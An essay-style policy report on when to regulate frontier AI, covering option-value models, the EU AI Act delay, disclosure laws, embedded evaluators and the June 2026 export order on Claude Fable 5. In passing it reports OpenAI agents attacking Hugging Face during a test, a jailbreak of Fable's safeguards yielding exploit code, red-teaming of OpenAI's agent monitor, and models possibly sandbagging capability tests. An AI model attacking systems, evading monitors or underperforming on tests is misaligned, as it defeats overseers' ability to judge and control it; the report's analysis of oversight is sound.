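The federal government acted suddenly on AI in 2026, as Ball had predicted, but before the break-in and in a way he disliked. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from around June, he complained that officials had imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. He also criticized a voluntary testing program that intelligence agencies would run using secret standards. He thinks a society copes with new technology best when many people can work out how to respond, and that leaving it to a few officials makes policy fragile. His prediction of sudden action proved more accurate than his hope that evidence would lead to careful, well-fitted law.

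Ball has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, so he now has a stake in the outcome, although he says he writes for himself. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September he called for an end to the AI race. He wrote that experts can no longer guarantee, or soon won't be able to guarantee, that frontier systems won't do dangerous and unpredictable things. He wants international coordination, with governments as partners in work on alignment, security and monitoring. He now sees the problem as much more urgent, but it is less certain that he has changed his mind about what legislators should do, because coordination could mean binding rules or merely cooperation.

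Ball still thinks the greatest long-run danger from AI is the concentration of power, because rulers may no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers (*These Parchment Barriers*). In October he urged a Harvard audience to reject the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

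Two of Ball's recent remarks count against his earlier case for waiting. In the June interview, he said that the most important decisions would increasingly come before any public release, when rules that apply at release don't yet cover them. A government that waits to see what happens in the market will therefore miss much of the evidence. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) also expects officials to make much of AI policy during a series of overlapping emergencies. Lawmakers who wait for proof of danger are then unlikely to get a quiet period in which to write a better bill.

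OpenAI has moved further than Ball has. *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called in November for enforceable safety standards, independent assessments and ways to shut down dangerous systems. These proposals resemble parts of the bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024.

### Europe legislates, then postpones

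The European Union, unlike the United States, passed a broad AI Act in 2024, but it postponed some of the Act's most important duties before they took effect. These duties cover "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets public benefits. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 delayed them by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the amendment delayed them by 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

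The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. That supports Ball, Narayanan and Kapoor, who warned against writing detailed categories before anyone knew how to apply them. The EU changed a major law only about two years after adopting it, which also weakens the fear of lock-in. Starting December 2, 2026, the same amendment bans AI apps that make fake nude images of real people. Hanson would expect this pattern, since everyone could see and understand that harm, while the dangers of biased hiring software are harder to observe.

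The postponement didn't extend to the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. When Casper and colleagues compared governments in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of their 15 goals and the United States only one. But many of the postponed duties would also produce evidence, because they require companies to keep logs, document their tests and monitor how their systems perform. Europeans will therefore wait at least another year to learn how these systems treat people who apply for jobs and benefits.

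## When does postponing rules pay, and when does it cost too much?

The EU's postponement may give companies better standards to work with, but Europeans will have less protection from biased hiring software in the meantime. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm could happen during it and how much anyone would learn from it. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s.

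### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much it is worth preserving. They showed that waiting has a value of its own if development is permanent and better information is coming. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value", though many writers just say "option value".

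Suppose a government can dam a wild valley now or in ten years. The dam is worth $60 million if built now. Left alone, the valley is equally likely to be worth $100 million or nothing, and biologists will know which in ten years. Building now gains $60 million and loses $50 million on average, a net gain of $10 million. Waiting costs $10 million in lost electricity but lets the government build only if the valley proves worthless. It then gains $50 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $25 million on average. An official who overlooked the coming information would expect to gain nothing by waiting and would build now.

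Both sides of the argument about AI rules can appeal to option value. Once a powerful model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. But a new regulatory agency may also be hard to get rid of, as Dean Ball warned, and the OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. Option value therefore favors delaying the technology or the rules to the extent that each is hard to reverse.

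A mistaken rule and a disaster that a rule could have prevented are rarely equally permanent. The United States wrote a ban on alcohol into its constitution, about the hardest kind of law to change, and still repealed it less than 14 years after it took effect. A catastrophe that killed most people could not be undone. But a rule can do lasting damage before its repeal, for instance by driving small companies out of business, so the comparison has to include the size and likelihood of each loss.

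### A model with two periods

Suppose a government can adopt a rule now, or wait for one period and decide then. Five quantities matter:

- p is the chance that AI is dangerous.
- h is the chance that, if AI is dangerous, the harm strikes during the wait.
- H is the size of that harm.
- r is the chance that the government learns the truth by the end of the wait.
- K is the loss from a rule that turns out to be needless.

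For simplicity, we assume that the rule prevents the harm completely, has no downside if AI is dangerous, and is permanent. A government that waits and learns nothing adopts the rule anyway, to be safe.

Acting now costs (1 − p) × K on average, because the rule is needless whenever AI is safe. Waiting costs p × h × H in expected harm, plus (1 − r) × (1 − p) × K for the cases where the government learns nothing and adopts a needless rule later. Waiting is therefore better when

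p × h × H < r × (1 − p) × K.

The left side is the expected harm during the wait. The right side is the option value of waiting, which is the chance of discovering that the rule is unnecessary, multiplied by what the government saves by not adopting it.

| Chance AI is dangerous (p) | Harm (H) | Loss from a needless rule (K) | Chance of learning in time (r) | Waiting pays if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
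| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 9% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 99% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 1% |

When the harm is only ten times as bad as a needless rule, waiting is nearly always right. When the harm is a hundred times as bad, a 10% chance of it happening during the wait is too high, even if the government is certain to learn the truth. If the government has only a 50% chance of learning the truth, the highest acceptable chance of harm falls by half.

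The last two rows help explain why sensible people disagree so strongly about postponement. Even if two people agree about everything else in the model, one who puts the chance of danger at 1% should wait almost regardless of h, while one who puts it at 50% should hardly ever wait. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can estimate p, but a government that waits is still acting as if the left side were smaller than the right.

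K depends on the rule. A duty to report accidents might cost a hundredth as much as a halt, so a government could sensibly adopt the duty immediately and postpone the halt. K is also smaller if the government can repeal the rule. Suppose a needless rule would cost 1 during the wait and another 9 afterwards. If the government is sure to learn by the end of the wait that the rule is needless and repeal it, only the cost of 1 counts, and the limit on h falls from 9% to 0.9%. If there is a 50% chance that vested interests block the repeal, the limit is about 5%.

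The model leaves out a lot. A rule might prevent only half the harm, which would double the limit on h. If the rule delayed cures for common diseases, K could approach H. If the harm were human extinction and the government cared about future generations, H would be so large that even a tiny risk would rule out waiting. The model also covers only one country, so it leaves out the possibility that a rule would just move development abroad. It also holds r fixed, although governments can often improve their chances of learning the truth.

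### How slowly should an economy adopt AI?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) use a more detailed model to study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology like AI while people find out whether it is dangerous. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". The more powerful the technology is by then, the more damage it does, and some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

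The example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it. The damage in each sector would be one to five times the value of the sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the new one by 2.6% or 3.8%. The formulas give the following adoption paths.

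| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have adopted, at 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

The economy should start using a faster-improving technology earlier but take longer to adopt it fully. Full adoption should take longer partly because a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay matters less. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

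Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a technology would do 4 units of damage to society, and the firm would bear only 2 of them. By their formulas, firms would then finish adopting in about 31 years instead of 43 at the lower growth rate, and in about 40 instead of 59 at the higher one. Only taxes or restrictions would slow them down, so reasons to delay the technology are often also reasons not to postpone the rules.

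A uniform tax on AI use wouldn't always be enough, because it can't change the order in which sectors adopt AI. Firms might start where AI is profitable for them but bad for everyone else, such as in spreading disinformation on social media. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely and high-risk ones have to wait. A government could do this without knowing whether a disaster was coming, as long as it knew roughly which sectors were dangerous.

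The example depends on rough guesses about damage and growth, and the 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. Its most questionable assumption is that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology.

### Learning that comes only from use

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's original paper had made the same assumption, that information about the land arrives whether or not anyone develops it. Fisher and Hanemann called this "independent learning". It is a reasonable assumption for a valley that biologists can study without damming it, but less so for a technology whose effects depend on what millions of people do with it.

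In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replaces this assumption with learning by doing. If AI is harmful, the chance of noticing the harm in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that uses it. Wide use therefore has the added benefit of revealing problems sooner.

Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. Benefits and damage in the second period count for 90% as much as in the first. The table shows how widely a government should allow AI in the first period. The figures are calculated directly from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft because two of the formulas derived there contain errors.

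| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn | If people learn from use and can stop | If people learn from use but can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full use | Full use | Full use |
| 20% | Full use | Full use | 69% |
| 28% | None | Full use | 42% |
| 35% | None | Full use | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

At a 35% risk, AI looks like a bad choice because the expected damage is 1.4 and the benefit is only 1. It is still worth trying if people can stop, since they would bear a bad result for only one period and could continue with confidence after a good one. If they can't stop, they should refuse it.

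Learning by doing also changes the two-period model of rules, in which a needless rule did much less harm if the government could repeal it. If people can learn only by using AI, and the rule prevents everyone from using it, nobody finds out that the rule was needless. A repealable rule then does as much harm as a permanent one, and the limit on h goes back up to 9%. Anyone who defends an early ban as temporary should therefore explain how people would learn enough to lift it.

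How much people have to use AI to learn about a danger depends on the danger. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as outside, and badly when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, AI might discourage students from studying but also give them a patient tutor, and only years of use will show which effect is larger. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had used them. A government can learn about that kind of danger without letting the public use the model, though somebody still has to train and test it.

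A sensible policy could treat these cases differently. A school can stop using an AI tutor at the end of a term, so letting some schools try one is a way to learn with little risk. Publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon can't be undone, so the chance to learn from the result is a poor reason to do it. Use has spread much faster than any plan of this kind would require. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch.

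In a later paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance. That supports postponing rules, but only where the damage is small enough for a company to pay for.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People learn about AI both by using it and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both in one model, where a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the government but is more willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

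They propose an adaptive speed limit. It caps how far the firm may go in each period, and the government revises it as evidence arrives. A firm below the cap pays nothing. They prove that this gives society the best guaranteed result when the government doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. If a firm that likes risk chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably has a good reason, and society benefits from its caution too.

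They also show that, among the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one a government would always still want to carry out later. A complicated tax schedule might look good today but become pointless once the technology had advanced, and a firm that expected the government to abandon it could plan around that. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, considered only learning by doing and arrived at a fixed tax with a firm limit on experiments.

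This is an argument for binding rules that change, and it answers part of Ball's worry about rules that outlast their reasons. But the proof doesn't determine how strict the limit should be, and it assumes a government that revises the limit as soon as it learns something, which no legislature can do. Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because people had since learned a lot from stronger systems without significant harm. They also thought the time for any limit might still be some way off. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

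### Laws take years and AI doubles in months

Suppose a law takes two years from first draft to taking effect. If the time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measure keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will become about 100 times as long in those two years. If drafting began when models could do 27-hour tasks, the law would take effect when they could do tasks of about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

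Two years is only an assumption. California's SB 1047 went from introduction to veto in less than eight months. The EU's AI Act took about 39 months from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, and most of its duties applied later. The table compares these periods using METR's latest doubling time and the seven-month doubling time it reported in 2025.

| Time a law takes | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months |
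|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 5-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| 39 months | 1,800-fold | 48-fold |

The two-year estimate is fairly robust to errors in METR's data. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, the growth would be 67-fold or 170-fold, and no change in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis was that large. AI performance on real work may improve more slowly than on the tests, but it is also changing quickly. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on four-to-eight-hour research tasks nearly tripled between March and October.

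The pace could also change while lawmakers are drafting. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping to develop them. If the doubling time fell by half after the first year of drafting, horizons would grow about 1,000-fold in two years instead of 100-fold. If progress slowed instead, a law written for rapid growth would be stricter than necessary.

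This speed makes postponement riskier. Suppose that, if AI is dangerous, the chance of harm is 1% in the first year and doubles each year, reaching 16% in the fifth. If a government could pass a law overnight, waiting three years would add about a 7% chance of harm, below the 9% limit in the two-period model. But if passing the law takes two years, acting now leaves the first two years unprotected, and waiting three years leaves all five unprotected. The wait then adds the risk from years three to five, about 25%. The same delay is now far too long because it leaves people unprotected when AI is most powerful.

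The same speed is a reason not to write technical details into the law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. A fixed compute threshold can also miss important changes. The Indian Express reported that METR was confident Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, so a rule based only on training compute would probably have missed it.

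Lawmakers can deal with both problems by starting early and letting a body that can act quickly set the limits. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked this way. Governments signed it in 1987, before scientists had confirmed what was causing the hole over Antarctica, and it first required wealthy countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. By 1992 its members had agreed that those countries would almost entirely stop using them by 1996. Members could tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list without asking every parliament to ratify a new treaty.

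Ozone was an easier problem because a few companies made the chemicals and their output was easy to measure in tons. An AI regulator would have to change both the limit and what it measured. But companies can't plan around rules that change without warning, and Ball's complaint about export controls with 90 minutes' notice shows how badly officials can use the power to change them. A statute could require notice and published reasons except in an emergency. But if each ordinary change took a year of consultation, horizons would grow tenfold before it took effect.

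## What can be done in the meantime?

Governments can prepare to regulate advanced AI before they are ready to write the rules. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, make the fullest case for doing so. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, and meanwhile to collect information, hire experts and work out which powers they would need. They argue that if AI may bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, even a measure with a 5% chance of helping is worth its cost.

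That reasoning works better for money than for political effort, though they would commit both almost without limit. As they note, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A minor AI bill could take the place of a more important one, so it matters what each measure achieves and how it can fail.

### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws could be short-lived, because the FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, would stop states from enforcing such rules.

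These laws put little burden on companies, because most were already publishing safety frameworks. Sending detailed reports privately to a regulator needn't add much more. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Private reports can also include trade secrets and security details that a company couldn't safely publish.

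A disclosure law can fail by defining incidents too narrowly. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report some cases in which a model deceives them, but not if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could therefore argue about whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt. The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. An engineer who came across a danger by accident might have to rely on weaker general protections.

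Definitions can also go out of date, which is why Winter and Bullock would let an agency update them. DeepSeek would have made SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold obsolete within months by building a leading model on a base whose final training run cost less than $6 million.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Disclosure laws depend on what companies write about themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, who could check those accounts from inside the companies. That would be a large change from June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the results before METR could publish them.

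Two investigations that began before these programs have produced useful findings. In one, a METR researcher and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own agents. According to METR, they found several new weaknesses. They also learned that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring some of its training runs, and the company has since said that it monitors every such run of its most capable models.

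In the other investigation, at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, METR estimated that the company's models now improve about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, since part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic hadn't released.

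Readers still have to take much of it on trust. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts by saying the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He may be right, but the same argument could justify hiding almost any evidence about how fast a company is progressing.

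The new programs differ a lot. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's agreement with METR. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed on November 16.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR researchers, with company laptops and office space | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
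| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and staff for each study; no access to internal chat |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block reports but can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data | Varies; OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. None of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises, which Mowshowitz considers an evaluator's main job. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, had asked colleagues why auditors were still haggling over access that Sam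 Altman had already promised, and says nobody had a good answer.

Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they examine are another weakness. METR takes no payment from these companies, though it accepts free use of their models. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should evaluate it. Paying evaluators from a public fund, or from a levy on all large developers, would remove much of the conflict of interest. A law would also be needed to keep a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report.

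### The order against Claude Fable 5

Knowing about a danger helps little if nobody has suitable powers to act on it. The American government was in roughly that position in June 2026.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation with AI companies. It asked them to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

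On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

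Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that a group of leading security experts made the same argument.

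Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal grounds for the controls. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license just by informing a company, when an export might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

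The department was stretching both grounds. It had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or used a rule about particular countries to require a license for every foreigner in the world. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many people thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's authority.

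On June 26 the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

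The government acted within three days of the release, and the company fixed the problem in under three weeks. Someone who favors waiting could reasonably call that a success that required no new law. But an export control was poorly suited to the danger. It would have let an American criminal keep using the model, while in practice it took the model away from Americans defending their own networks.

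The order also set no standard. Anthropic thinks no developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, so a rule barring any model with a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) warned that without broader safety rules, the department might have only one-off private orders to use. Some people suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labeled a supply chain risk in February. There were no published criteria against which to test that suspicion.

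Altman, whose company had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, said extensive testing was not a bad idea, but he disliked the idea of "the government picking the customers" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law.

### Promises with a trigger

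A conditional commitment sets out in advance what will happen if a model shows a specified ability. People who disagree about when that ability will arrive can still agree on the response. If the ability never arrives, the commitment imposes almost no burden.

Anthropic has the longest experience with such promises. In May 2025, in line with its policy, it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. But the company had also promised in 2023 to define the next danger level, with detailed warning signs, before it reached this one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it hadn't fully done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated.

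The same difficulty arose again in November 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR took the findings about Anthropic's speed as evidence that the company had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood. Because the company sets the threshold, measures itself against it and can change the policy at any time, Mowshowitz calls the current version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

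A trigger also needs a standard of certainty. If the trigger were a doubling of speed, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would leave it unclear whether Anthropic had reached it. The rule would already be in effect if a doubling only had to be plausible, but not if it had to be nearly certain.

A law could avoid some of these problems by having one body measure and another decide. Suppose Congress had passed a rule before June for public models whose safeguards someone had bypassed. The rule would apply if the model could then break into at least 12 of 40 realistic test networks that the best freely downloadable model can't break into. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would do the testing.

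| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Give CAISI the model and the reported bypass | Developer | 1 day |
| Test the model on the 40 networks | CAISI | 3 days |
| Decide whether the rule applies, and publish the reasons | Head of the department's export bureau | 1 day |
| Block the bypass | Developer | 2 days |
| Test the fix | CAISI | 1 day |
| If the fix fails, refuse all hacking-related requests | Developer | Immediately |
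| Renew the restriction with new evidence, or let it end | Head of the export bureau | Within 21 days |

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the process would have ended by the fifth day without any restriction, because weaker models could do the same things. If the bypass had been more serious, users would have lost one function on the eighth day and kept the rest of the model. Eight days is too long if criminals are already using a bypass, so the bureau would also need the power to suspend the affected function for 72 hours while CAISI ran its tests.

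A larger test is less likely to give a wrong result by chance. If the rule is triggered by 3 or more successes on 10 networks, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would trigger it in 7% of tests, and one that succeeds half the time would fail to trigger it in about 5%. With 40 networks and a threshold of 12 successes, both error rates fall below 1%. But a model that recognizes the test and holds back could still avoid triggering the rule, however many networks are used.

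The comparison with downloadable models also has a drawback. Once those models can break into the same networks, the rule no longer applies, however dangerous hacking has become. The government would then have to rely on better defenses. It would also need testers who can start work at any hour, and the United States has invested little in them. Winter and Bullock say Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much money as CAISI.

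### Powers in reserve and rules that expire

Winter and Bullock propose no new emergency powers, because a power to shut down a dangerous model could also be used to punish a company that had displeased the president. They think the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic already looks like an abuse of that kind. They prefer measures that are harder to misuse, such as a "reserve corps" of outside experts whom the government could call in during an emergency.

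The June order is a reason to doubt that choice. Officials had no power suited to the situation, so they used one that didn't fit and had fewer limits than Congress would probably have set. A narrow reserve power, with a published trigger, a short time limit and a quick appeal to a court, could be safer than leaving officials to improvise. Officials would still need to practice using it, because a government that had never tested its shutdown procedure might find during an emergency that it had no working contact at the company, or that copies of the model were running in another country.

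Companies can also hold powers in reserve. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had met no resistance. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee, so it can't tell whether the committee used its power well.

An expiry clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It makes a rule whose effects are uncertain easier to pass and forces someone to review the evidence again. The clause can fail because legislators make the rule permanent or because they let it lapse by not acting. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress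 didn't act, and supporters have not been able to restore it.

Requiring frequent renewal can cause useful rules to lapse. A rule with an 80% chance of renewal every two years would have only a 41% chance of lasting ten years. Rules that cost little, such as incident reporting, should therefore continue unless legislators repeal them. Expensive or intrusive rules, such as a halt to training, are better suited to expiry dates, although development could restart at a dangerous moment if a halt expired during a political deadlock.

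### Inspections before a treaty

Countries can test ways of checking an agreement long before they are ready to sign one. In 1976, scientists from several countries began studying how to detect secret nuclear tests with earthquake sensors. They ran trial data exchanges for years before governments adopted a complete test ban in 1996. In 1988, American and Soviet teams each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The 1996 ban still hasn't entered into force, but its monitoring stations have detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

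AI has no equivalent of an earthquake sensor, but researchers have proposed ways to check how models are trained. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips could occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, and an inspector would repeat a few short stretches of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched.

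Suppose a company divides its record into 10,000 stretches and falsifies 5% of them. An inspector who repeats the computation for 50 stretches chosen at random has a 92% chance of catching a false one, and needs only 0.5% of the original computation. If the company falsifies 1%, the chance falls to about 40%. The inspector also can't use this method to find chips that the company never declared, and may learn valuable secrets by repeating part of a run.

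Governments could try such methods at home first. Daniel Kokotajlo has suggested limiting the share of computing power that a company uses for research. To enforce such a limit by law, regulators would need to distinguish research from ordinary use, which is much the same problem that treaty inspectors would face. Although no method will make a government want a treaty, even failed trials would help negotiators avoid promising checks that don't work.

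### Do temporary measures replace decisions, or outlive them?

One objection to disclosure laws is that a government can pass one and then tell voters it has dealt with AI. California gives this objection some support. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the new law leaves out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement.

Winter and Bullock reply that modest measures don't displace stricter ones, such as a treaty against frontier development, because the stricter ones have no realistic chance in the near future. They wrote that in April, before company leaders asked for a slowdown and legislators in London and Washington introduced bans. The chance of stricter measures is still small, but it is now harder to dismiss. A better reply is to build a decision about further limits into the temporary measure. For example, a reporting law could require Congress to vote on such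 limits within 60 days of a stated trigger, though Congress could still vote no or change its own procedure.

Other critics fear that temporary measures will become permanent, as Ball warned about early rules in general. Firms that earn money from audits, for instance, will lobby for more of them. A conditional rule at least imposes few burdens until its condition is met. Licensing or emergency powers are more worrying and should come with an expiry date and an independent review.

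Winter and Bullock also consider the fear that officials given a new power will look for reasons to use it. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, but this is weak protection when the politicians want to misuse the power. Still, in June the government acted forcefully without a power designed for such cases, so withholding one is unlikely to stop officials from acting.

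Preparation may take too long. Winter and Bullock expect it to take years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, while METR, though not confident, saw no major obstacle to rapid progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. Governments should therefore begin with what they can do in weeks, such as widening the definition of a reportable incident and protecting evaluators' right to publish. They should start recruiting at the same time, because that will take the longest.
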